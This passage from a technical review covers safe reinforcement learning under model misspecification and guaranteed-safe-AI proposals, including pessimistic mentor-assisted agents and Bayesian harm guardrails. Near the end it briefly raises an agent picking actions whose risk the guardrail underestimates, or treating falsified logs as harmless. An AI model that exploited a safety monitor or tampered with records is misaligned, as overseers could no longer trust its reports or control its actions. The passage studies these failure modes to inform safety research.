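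Comparing a safe agent with competitors has a similar weakness. SOOPER matched or beat the other safe methods in its first experiments, but SBSRL later earned more reward. When Wendl and colleagues or Vignola and colleagues call a result near-optimal, the reward is close to the best anyone has reached on the task, which could still be well below the best possible.

Researchers could get a better reference value in simulation by giving a planner the true dynamics and a lot of computing time. The reward of the best safe policy it found would be a lower limit on the optimum. For small problems with finitely many states and actions, linear programming gives the optimum exactly. A pendulum's state has only two components, so a fine grid would give a good approximation. Comparing an agent's reward with the reference value would show whether the agent had stopped at a safe but inferior policy, like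 the delivery robot that always took the carpet.

### Were the models well calibrated?

The experiments measured reward and cost, but not how often the true dynamics lay within the model's bands. Wendl and colleagues cite how well SOOPER performed when they describe their uncertainty estimates as reliable. Vignola and colleagues call a model empirically calibrated after training it on recorded data.

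Good performance is only indirect evidence of calibration. The failures of the best-guess models show that they underestimated some costs. The pessimistic versions succeeded, so their added caution was enough to offset this on the policies the agents ran, but their bands could still have missed the true dynamics where this did no harm. An agent with a very cautious fallback could also stay safe with a poor model.

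Coverage would be easy to measure directly in a simulator. A researcher can put the robot in any state, apply any action, average out the noise and check whether the result lies within the band. If checks at a thousand randomly chosen points found no misses, the researcher could be 95% confident that the bands miss at no more than 0.3% of such points. Checking the states and actions that the planner tends to choose would be even more informative because of model exploitation.

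Even this would fall short of the theorems' condition, but it would help show whether an agent was safe because its model was calibrated or for some other reason. Such checks would be much harder on the real race car, because nobody can put it into every combination of position, speed and steering angle, and some of the most important combinations end in a crash.

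## What happens if the true environment lies outside the model class, and can anyone tell?

The safety proof requires the true dynamics f* to lie in the plausible set. Under *misspecification*, f* lies outside the assumed model class, so the bands may miss it however much data the robot collects. A small miss may still cause only limited harm, depending on its size and the length of the episode.

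### What a small miss can cost

Suppose every component of f* lies at most ε outside its band, at every state and action. Wherever f* is outside, move it to the nearest edge of the band. The result is a function f′ in the plausible set, so any certified policy π has J_c(π, f′) ≤ d. In any one step f′ and f* differ by at most √d_x ε, and the earlier limit on cost differences gives

J_c(π, f*) ≤ d + √d_x T² C_max ε/σ_w.

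The extra term has the same form as SBSRL's safety margin, with ε in place of ζ. With four state components, a cost of at most 1 per step and noise of half a centimetre, an error of 0.001 cm can add up to 10 units of cost over 50 steps and up to 40 over 100 steps.

These are worst-case limits, but cost can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the robot drifts towards a shelf by 0.1 cm per step more than any plausible model predicts, and each centimetre closer to the shelf adds 0.02 to the cost of each step. The unpredicted cost is about 2.6 units after 50 steps and 10.1 after 100.

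More data don't reduce the extra term, because it doesn't contain σ_n. They do narrow the bands, so the robot becomes more certain while the miss stays the same. A designer who knew ε could subtract the extra term from the budget and keep the guarantee, but ε is usually unknown.

### Mistakes about reward and mistakes about cost

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, studied a simpler problem without states or safety limits. A learner repeatedly picks a setting and receives a noisy reward. The true reward function may violate the norm bound B but lies within ε of some function that satisfies the bound.

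The learner's readings come from the true function, so they pull the GP's estimate away from the nearby function. Bogunovic and Krause prove that after N readings this shift is at most ε√N/σ_w times σ, and they widen the bands by that amount. In the sliding example, with ε = 0.1 cm and noise of 0.5 cm, the correction adds 2 to β after 100 readings and 20 after 10,000.

At speeds the robot often tries, σ shrinks about as fast as √N grows, so the added width stays close to ε. At other speeds, the correction can become very large. If the robot always brakes at 1.0 m/s, σ at 1.5 m/s never drops below about 0.80 cm, and after 10,000 readings the correction there is 16 cm. The actual shift in this case is at most 0.06 cm, but the general formula does not use this tighter bound.

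With the wider bands, the learner's cumulative regret contains a term of order εN√γ. Bogunovic and Krause also show that no algorithm can avoid a regret of order εN in general. For example, suppose all speeds earn the same reward except one exact speed, which earns ε more. The learner has no realistic chance of finding that speed, so it loses ε in every round. With ε = 0.1, that is 100 points in 1,000 rounds.

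For reward, this may be acceptable. The consequences are different if the model is wrong about cost.

| Error in the model | Consequence | Does running the chosen policy reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward too high | The robot may choose a worse policy | Yes, it earns less than predicted |
| Reward too low | The robot may pass over a better policy | No |
| Cost too high | The robot may reject a safe policy | No |
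| Cost too low | The robot may exceed its budget | Yes, but only after the harm |

An algorithm can use low rewards to find out how wrong its model is. In one version of the problem, Bogunovic and Krause run several copies of the learner, each with a different guess of the model error ε and a corresponding limit on its regret. They drop a copy when its rewards are too low to be consistent with that limit. With a million rounds and an information gain of 10, eight copies are enough. If ε instead described error in the cost model, a guess that was too small might be discovered only when the copy exceeded the budget. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* accordingly warns that algorithms for misspecified bandits may try unsafe settings.

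The GP gives no warning either, because its σ doesn't depend on the readings.

### What happens when the norm bound is a guess

Bogunovic and Krause list several causes of misspecification, including a wrong kernel, an overly smooth function class, and badly estimated settings. The norm bound B is a particular problem. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reviews the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, for example as a kind of energy that penalises rapid variation, and finds none that engineers could use to choose a value for B from what they realistically know.

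The paper then tests how much a wrong norm bound B affects SafeOpt, the machine-tuning method. A setting is safe if its performance stays above a threshold. The researchers generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials in each run. Versions that use a norm bound were allowed a failure probability δ of 1%. The last column shows LoSBO, the paper's alternative, which doesn't use B.

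| Result | Rule of thumb, β = 2 | B = 2.5, too small | B = 10, correct | B = 20, too large | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs, average over functions | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe runs, worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that didn't get started | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% | 0.02% |
| Final performance, relative to the optimum | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% | 90.9% |

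The theorem limits the failure probability to 1% for each function separately. With B = 2.5, the failure probability averaged 0.86% across functions but was 13.4% for the worst one, so the guarantee did not hold for that function. An engineer with a single machine can't rely on the average, because that machine may be like the worst function.

Doubling the correct value of B kept the algorithm safe but prevented it from starting in about two thirds of the runs. It's also hard to say which values of B are cautious, since nobody knows what a typical value is.

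A wrong length scale can be dangerous too. If the assumed length scale is too long, readings at one setting narrow the bands at other settings about which they provide little information. In the experiments, SafeOpt made unsafe trials when the length scale was four times too long, even with the correct norm. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often this happened, reporting 12.57% of all runs but only 9.43% for the worst function. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made no visible difference to performance.

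### A safety rule without the norm

LoSBO is the algorithm mentioned earlier that bases safety on a limit L on how fast the function can change and a limit E on the size of the noise. It uses the GP only to decide which safe setting to try next. After a reading y at setting x, the algorithm may try any setting x′ for which

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. For example, suppose the robot must stop at least 5 cm from a shelf. At 1.0 m/s it measures a gap of 12 cm, with an error of at most 1 cm, and the gap can change by at most 20 cm for each m/s of speed. The robot may then try any speed within (12 − 1 − 5)/20 = 0.3 m/s of the old one.

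The proof is that the true gap at 1.0 m/s is at least y − E and shrinks by at most L|x − x′| between there and the new speed. If L and E are correct, safety is certain, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ. A bad kernel can then slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

LoSBO also performed best in the experiments, but the researchers gave it a valid L by measuring the slope of the true function and adding 10%, so the experiments don't show what happens when L is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues write that practitioners have to judge the slope and noise limits case by case. The paper doesn't prove that LoSBO finds the best setting it can safely reach.

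The rule is harder to apply to the robot's dynamics. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no finite E is valid. LoSBO also directly measures the quantity that has to stay safe in each trial, while a robot has to predict the cost of 50 steps from a one-step model.

### Hidden loads, a waxed floor and cautious data

Even with the right norm bound, a model can be wrong because its state leaves something out. Suppose the robot's parcels make it drift 1 mm to the left per step on some trips and 1 mm to the right on others, but its state doesn't include the load. No single function f* describes its movement. A model can treat the drift as noise that averages to zero, and if this noise were independent from step to step, the robot would typically be about 0.7 cm off course after 50 steps. But the drift keeps the same direction throughout a trip, so the robot is 5 cm off course every time. Hidden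 state can also prevent learning altogether, as when a box blocked LAMBDA's view of its goal.

The dynamics may also change. Suppose the robot has braked 1,000 times at one speed and slid exactly as far as the simulator predicts, apart from noise. Someone then waxes the floor, and the robot slides 1.5 cm farther. After 100 more readings, the GP estimates an excess of only about 0.14 cm, because it gives the old readings the same weight as the new ones. With β = 7.5 and noise of 0.5 cm, the upper edge of the band is at about 0.25 cm, which is 1.25 cm below the true excess. Waxing the floor violates the assumption that f* stays the same, even though the old and new floors could each satisfy the norm bound B = 2.

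A designer can catch this kind of change by checking the outcomes separately. The average of four readings on the waxed floor would be six standard errors from the old prediction, so an alarm could go off almost immediately. The robot could then discard its old data and return to a policy that is safe on either floor. The alarm still needs a few readings on the new floor, and it can't check a route the robot hasn't driven.

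Safe exploration makes this last limitation worse, because all the data come from states that the agent already considers safe. Cautious driving doesn't make a correct model worse, but a model that is accurate at low speeds and wrong at high speeds will pass every test while the robot drives slowly. The robot therefore has to rely on the model's high-speed predictions before it can test them.

### Why finite data can't rule out a miss

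Suppose a 20-metre aisle has a 2 cm gap between two floor plates, and a robot's wheels jolt sideways when they cross it. The model assumes a smooth floor, so its bands do not include the jolt. If the designer tests the model at 1,000 random positions along the aisle, there is a 37% chance that none falls on the gap. The bands are wrong at only 0.1% of positions, but the robot crosses the gap on every trip.

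Testing at more positions makes this gap easier to find, but there could always be a narrower one that the tests miss. However many readings fall inside the bands, they can't show that the bands are right everywhere, although a single reading far outside a band is strong evidence that it is wrong.

Assuming a bound B on the function's norm closes this loophole. Wenzel and colleagues give an inequality that limits how far a function can depart from the smoothest curve through a set of noise-free readings. If readings at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s both show no excess sliding, then with the kernel from the sliding example, the excess at 1.25 m/s is at most 0.17 times B.

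| Norm bound B | Largest possible excess at 1.25 m/s |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 cm |
| 20 | 3.5 cm |
| 200 | 35 cm |

The two readings are the same in every row, so the designer can't tell from them which row applies. A third reading at 1.25 m/s would settle the question for that speed but leave smaller gaps on either side.

Wenzel and colleagues note that a function with no finite norm is easy to detect from noise-free samples, because the norm of the fitted curve keeps growing as the samples get denser. But this growth may not begin until the samples are dense enough to pick up the irregularity, which for the gap in the floor could mean one every 2 cm.

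### What the proposed repairs cover

Several methods try to correct a model's uncertainty or replace the norm bound with a quantity that is easier to know. Some provide only *average coverage*, like a forecaster's calibration, but the safety proof needs *uniform coverage*, which means the model's error bounds must hold at every state and action. Uniform coverage also still holds when the policy changes, because it doesn't depend on which states the robot visits.

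| Repair | Coverage | After a change of policy | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Average | May fail | New transitions resemble the recorded ones |
| Conformal prediction | Average | May fail | New cases resemble the held-out ones |
| Slope limit | Uniform | Still holds | The limits on slope and noise are correct |
| Norm estimated from data | Uniform, if the estimate is high enough | Still holds | The true function resembles random ones, or is extra smooth |
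| Simulators with a bounded gap to reality | Uniform, if the penalty covers the gap everywhere | Still holds | The limit on the gap is correct |

### Recalibration

The method of Kuleshov and colleagues compares a model's predictions with outcomes that weren't used to train it. Suppose the model predicts that outcomes will fall below a certain level 95% of the time, but only 80 of 100 do. The method relabels that level as the 80% level and finds a higher one for 95%. With enough independent data from a fixed source, the corrected percentages are right on average.

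The correction depends only on the predicted percentage, so it is the same on the open floor and beside the shelves. It therefore can't help the model in the earlier example, whose 90% intervals were always right on the open floor and always wrong beside the shelves. Their overall coverage was already 90%, so the correction would leave them unchanged.

Malik and colleagues recalibrate the model after each round of data collection. This helps the model adapt to a new policy, but only after the robot has run that policy. Their method also uses data from all previous rounds, so many old transitions can outweigh the new ones.

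Recalibration can still improve reward when the model class is wrong. Malik and colleagues tested it on bandit problems with an algorithm that assumes a linear relationship between inputs and rewards. It made no significant difference on artificial data that were linear, but it often helped a lot on real data, where the relationship may not be linear. In one task based on census data, it raised the total reward from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200.

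Their inventory experiment shows why this isn't enough for a constraint. An agent ordered perishable goods for a shop and lost points for both waste and unmet demand. Recalibration reduced unmet demand from 5.4% to 2.8% but increased waste from 1.0% to 2.2%. The total loss fell, as intended, but the recalibrated agent would have broken a separate 2% limit on waste that the original agent would have met.

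### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of a band directly from errors on held-out data. For example, a designer could run one policy for 99 extra episodes and record each episode's largest error as a multiple of the model's σ. The designer then uses the fifth largest of these 99 numbers as β. In a new episode with the same policy, every outcome will lie within the resulting bands with a probability of at least 95%.

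This works even if the kernel is wrong, the norm is infinite or the model is a neural network. It requires only that the new episode be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 episodes was equally likely. That condition generally fails if the floor changes or the robot switches to another policy.

The method therefore suits a policy the robot has already run many times, whereas safe learning needs a guarantee for the next policy before its first episode. Vignola and colleagues likewise describe the guarantees of conformal prediction as typically post hoc. A designer can sometimes correct for a change of policy by giving more weight to old episodes that resemble those the new policy would produce. That can't work if the old policy never did what the new policy will do, for example if the robot always took the detour and will now drive between the shelves.

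### Estimating the norm from data

The simplest estimate of an unknown function's norm is the norm of the GP's best guess. *PACSBO* (2024) warns that this estimate may be too optimistic and lead to safety violations. Its method trains a small neural network on artificial functions with known norms to learn how far to correct the estimate.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* adds a statistical guarantee. Its algorithm generates random functions that fit the robot's readings up to noise, calculates their norms, and uses one of the largest as B. By the paper's formula, 130 random functions are enough for 99% confidence that B is high enough with a probability of at least 95%.

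The theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. A designer can't check this because there is only one true function. The designer also chooses the range from which the algorithm draws the random functions' weights, and a wider range gives larger norms, so the designer is now guessing that range instead of B. If the storeroom floor has a narrow gap that the random functions tend not to have, the estimate of B may be too low.

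The extrapolation method of Wenzel and colleagues relies on extra smoothness instead. Suppose the smoothest curves through noise-free samples have squared norms of 3.2, 3.6 and 3.8 at spacings of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. These numbers fit the formula 4 − 2 × spacing, which gives 4 at zero spacing, so the estimated norm is √4 = 2.

The extrapolation relies on a theorem that, for a sufficiently smooth function, the remaining error shrinks like a power of the spacing, so it works only once the samples are dense enough to show that pattern. A spike narrower than 0.1 could leave all three numbers unchanged. The method also applies only to kernels with limited smoothness, such as many Matérn kernels, so it doesn't cover the squared exponential kernel in the sliding example.

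### Simulators with a bounded gap to reality

A designer with a simulator may know more about the simulator's errors than about a norm. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy entirely in simulation, and the policy is meant to be safe on its first run on the real robot. The method builds on *domain randomisation*, which trains a policy in many versions of a simulator with different values for properties such as friction.

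Their main inequality says that the real cost of a policy is at most its average simulated cost plus

κ/(1 − κ) × L_C × the average gap between simulated and real next states.

Here κ is the discount factor, and L_C bounds how much the expected future cost can change per unit change in the state. With κ = 0.99, L_C = 1 per centimetre and an average gap of 0.01 cm, the real cost can be about 1 unit higher than the simulated cost. The formula may grow faster than the effective horizon, 1/(1 − κ), because L_C may itself grow with the horizon. This happens when the robot drifts towards the shelf and every centimetre of drift adds cost at every later step.

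If the designer adds to the simulated cost a penalty at least as large as this term, any policy within budget in simulation is also within budget in reality. The robot can switch between such policies because the penalty is at least as large as the gap between simulation and reality at every state and action.

Calculating the exact penalty requires data from the real robot, so SPiDR estimates it. At each step, it predicts the next state with several randomised simulators and multiplies the variance of their predictions by a constant λ. SPiDR proves that a suitable λ makes this penalty large enough if the mismatch between simulation and reality is bounded, but it chooses λ empirically. Because the penalty is proportional to the variance, reducing the spread of the predictions tenfold reduces the penalty a hundredfold.

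As with an ensemble of networks, the penalty misses any error that all the simulators share, such as leaving out the gap between the floor plates.

SPiDR nevertheless did well in tests with large mismatches. In six tasks that moved a policy from one simulator to another, it always met the constraint, while ordinary domain randomisation never did. In one of these tasks, the training simulator for a race car left out some of the relevant physics, and only SPiDR stayed safe. In the three tasks where the researchers varied the number of simulators used to estimate the penalty, eight were enough.

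The researchers also tested the policies on a real remote-controlled car and a four-legged robot. SPiDR kept the average cost within budget on both, whereas domain randomisation far exceeded the budget despite meeting it in simulation. The four-legged robot completed all its trials without falling when it used SPiDR, but with RAMU, a competing method designed to handle model errors, it followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

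The experiments used five trials with the car and ten with the four-legged robot. That is enough to detect a large difference in average cost, but ten trials would have about a 90% chance of missing a hazard that occurs once in a hundred runs.

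## Does the same assumption support limits on harm from more general AI systems?

The safety proof requires only that the true environment be among the models the agent uses to check its plans, so very little of it is specific to robotics. Researchers have applied the same argument to AI systems with much wider tasks. Suppose the owner of the storeroom wants an AI system to run the whole business, including ordering stock, writing software and dealing with customers. The model class then has to be a broad set of hypotheses about the world. The theory replaces the norm bound with the assumption that the true hypothesis has a positive prior weight.

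Most of the convergence theory doesn't carry over to more general AI systems. It assumes that each episode returns the robot to the start, but a bankrupt business can't be reset. It usually also assumes smooth dynamics, whereas changing one word in a contract can reverse the outcome. And nobody can write down a cost function that covers every kind of harm such a system might do.

### Why a general agent shouldn't try everything

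Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are certain to become optimal in every environment a computer program could simulate. Optimal here means that the agent's expected future reward approaches the best still possible from its current position. This standard is lenient because an agent that has ruined itself counts as optimal once its actions no longer matter. Even so, they proved that for every possible event, including its own destruction, such an agent eventually either causes the event or loses the ability to cause it.

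The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose a robot has driven into a wall six times and gained nothing. Some computable environment matches this experience but gives the highest possible reward forever once the robot hits the wall a seventh time. To be optimal in that environment as well, the robot has to hit the wall again. If it still gains nothing, another environment gives the same reward after the eighth collision. If each collision has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, it has a 5% chance of surviving 300 of them.

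The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. The robots in the earlier theorems avoid the problem because their dynamics don't change from one collision to the next and they try only certified policies.

An agent can also weigh the likely benefit of exploring against what it would lose by exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always earns half a point, while another earns nothing until an unknown date and a full point from then on. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and earns nothing, it becomes 99% sure the date will never come, and it stops trying. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, but an agent that stops exploring may miss the best policy.

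### Planning for the worst with a mentor's help

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, chose a more modest target. Their agent has a mentor, either a person or a trusted program, who can choose an action whenever the agent asks. The agent should end up doing at least as well as the mentor. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share β of the total, such as 95%.
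2. It finds the plan with the highest worst-case reward under the models it kept.
3. It draws one world model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour at random from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate what the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the plan's worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, the agent follows its plan.

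Unlike LAMBDA, this agent is pessimistic about reward and leaves exploration to the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would earn from the same position, and that the chance of asking for help falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

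1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world model. The constant c_E comes from the proof, which uses a "doom model" that is identical to the true model until E happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so data can't change the ratio of their weights, and c_E is that ratio.

The true model's weight probably never falls far below its starting value, as in the earlier example with a thousand candidate models. If β is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps the doom model. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

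This works without anyone defining E, as long as the model class includes a program that could detect it. The same β also protects against all events with a large enough c_E at once, much as the robot's error bands hold everywhere at once. But the proof applies equally to a first success and a first disaster, so the agent may refuse to launch any new product until the mentor has launched one.

The true model's prior weight may also be extremely small. Cohen and Hutter note that a class containing every computable world model would make their assumption innocuous. If each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior weight, a true model that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. With c_E = 10⁻⁶, a 95% guarantee then requires 1 − β to be about 5 × 10⁻³⁸, so the agent has to plan for almost every hypothesis that the data haven't ruled out. If the mentor's demonstrations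 first raised the true model's weight to 0.1, 1 − β could be 5 × 10⁻⁹.

The theorem compares the agent with its mentor, not with the best safe policy. If the mentor always takes the wide detour and earns 60 points, an agent that also earns 60 meets the guarantee, even though the slow passage would safely earn 80. The agent can sometimes do better than its mentor, as in one example where the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 point and one worth half a point, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter also prove that as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take, provided that a program in the class can recognise such actions. Enough pessimism to make the agent safe can therefore also prevent it from ever taking the slow passage.

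The results don't specify how long any of this takes, and the calculations are intractable except for very simple model classes.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Cohen and Hutter compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's current position, so an agent that has already bankrupted the business can still meet their reward guarantee, because the mentor couldn't earn anything from there either. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter comparison, in which the agent and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately.

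The paper illustrates the difficulty with two unmarked actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent can't safely learn which is which by trial and error, because a wrong choice can't be undone. It needs information from another source, in this case the mentor.

The agent predicts what the mentor would do in the current situation. If the mentor has already taken that action in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent acts alone. Otherwise, it asks the mentor for help. It also asks occasionally in familiar situations to improve its predictions. The longer the agent will operate, the more similar two situations must be before it may act without help.

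Over T steps, both the reward lost relative to the mentor and the number of questions grow no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of components in the state. The average loss per step and the share of steps with a question both approach zero, but very slowly. With one component, the formula gives a question on 1% of steps after 10⁸ steps. With four, as for the storeroom robot, it takes 10²⁰ steps, or about 3 trillion years at one step per second. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could improve these figures a lot.

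The proof reintroduces a kind of smoothness by assuming that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent's measure of similarity would have to treat the two spots as very different. The agent must also measure similarity without error, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is a major open problem.

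The assumption about the model class also applies to the mentor instead of the environment, so the mentor's policy must belong to a known class. If the mentor acts badly, the guarantee only ensures that the agent does about as badly.

An agent with a mentor can sometimes reach the best policy. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The agent then achieves optimal reward in the limit, even if the mentor never does. That proof covers finitely many states and hypotheses, so it avoids the difficulty of generalising to new situations.

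### Computing a limit on the probability of harm

A designer can also separate the safety check from the agent that plans. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a *guardrail* that calculates an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and rejects the action if this bound exceeds a threshold.

The guardrail relies on the assumption that one of the hypotheses is right, though we don't know which. The average of their predictions of harm may be too low if the right hypothesis is in the minority. The highest prediction can't be too low, but using it could let a single far-fetched hypothesis block every action. The guardrail therefore uses the highest prediction among the hypotheses that are still plausible.

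Suppose the AI system that runs the business proposes to delete some old records. It started with four theories, each with a prior weight of 0.25, and now has these beliefs:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the records | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| The tax office may ask for them | 0.25 | 1% |
| A supplier still uses them | 0.04 | 2% |
| They are the only list of customers with a faulty product | 0.01 | 60% |

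The average predicted chance of harm is 1%. The guardrail finds the plausible theories by going through them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all the more probable ones. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept. The highest prediction among them is then a valid upper limit on the chance of harm, by the same argument as for robots.

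For δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0125. With α = 0.012, the guardrail drops the last theory and the limit is 2%. For δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.0025, so the guardrail keeps the last theory and the limit is 60%. With a threshold of 5%, the system is allowed to delete the records in the first case but not in the second, although its beliefs are the same.

This result allows the data to depend on the system's earlier actions. If the observations are instead independent draws from one fixed source, and all theories make different predictions, the guardrail works without α or the true theory's prior weight. It scores each theory by multiplying its posterior weight by its predicted harm, then uses the prediction of the highest-scoring theory. After enough data, this prediction is never too low, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. In the example, the theory about the faulty product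 scores highest, so the limit is 60%.

Both results require a finite or countable list of theories that includes the true one. If the true theory is missing, the maximum may be too low, as when the true dynamics lie outside a robot's bands.

### Caution and usefulness in the exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten actions, up to 25 rounds and 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards. The game "exploded" and ended if a reward was above a certain level, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

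With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment shows the trade-off, but it doesn't show that the new guardrail is better than averaging. The theorem would give a 95% guarantee in this game only if α were below 0.00005.

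Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 rounds would be 93%. The limit for each action has to be much stricter than the total risk people would accept, as with a robot's budget per episode.

The guardrail also has to learn what counts as harm. Suppose one theory predicts harm when customers are hurt, and another predicts it when the company's log records that customers are hurt. While the log is accurate, no amount of data can favour the correct theory. A system that used only the theory about the log might not treat falsifying the log as harmful. Bengio and colleagues propose making α small enough to keep both theories. The guardrail can then reject the first attempt to tamper with the log, provided the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

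They leave open how to limit excessive caution and how to correct for errors when a neural network estimates the posterior weights. An agent might even learn to choose actions whose risk the network underestimates, which would be another form of model exploitation.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts such methods into a general framework with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or it proves an upper limit on the probability that the system doesn't.

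The world model plays the role of the plausible set. It should give probabilities where these are known and otherwise only a range of possibilities, as a robot's error band does. For example, it might allow for a set of ways people could behave, and the verifier would have to check the system against each one. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator is near the bottom of their scale, models that human experts have fully audited are in the middle, and models with a proven link to the laws of physics are higher.

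Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. The talk criticises a related proposal to require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans, because such a proof would take biological knowledge that nobody has. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, likewise argues that proofs apply to simplified models and not to the world. For instance, a proof about a Mars lander's software doesn't rule out a short circuit.

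*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be useful without being exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will be below 50 degrees is accurate if it turns out to be 20. The model has to be a "sound overapproximation", meaning it allows for everything that could really happen. This is essentially the condition that a well-calibrated model meets with high probability. The reply clarifies what the proof needs, but it doesn't explain how anyone could know that a model of something as complex as a business or an economy allows for everything that could happen. If the model's ranges are very wide, the verifier may be unable to approve any useful action, as with a robot's bands.

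Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because a dangerous system only has to predict the results of its own plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose.

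Small errors in the world model can also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for 10 steps has at least a 99% chance of being safe. For 1,000 steps, that guaranteed minimum falls to about 37%. They suggest approving a system for a limited time and monitoring it for signs that the world model is wrong. If such signs appear, a backup system could take over, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

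*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which the verifier only has to prove that a simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety. SOOPER's fallback works similarly. Such designs help if there is some warning before the harm, but not if the first sign of an error is irreversible harm.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on this framework. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for the task because it expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), writes that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and verification,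 starting with applications in cybersecurity. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs, which people will still have to check.
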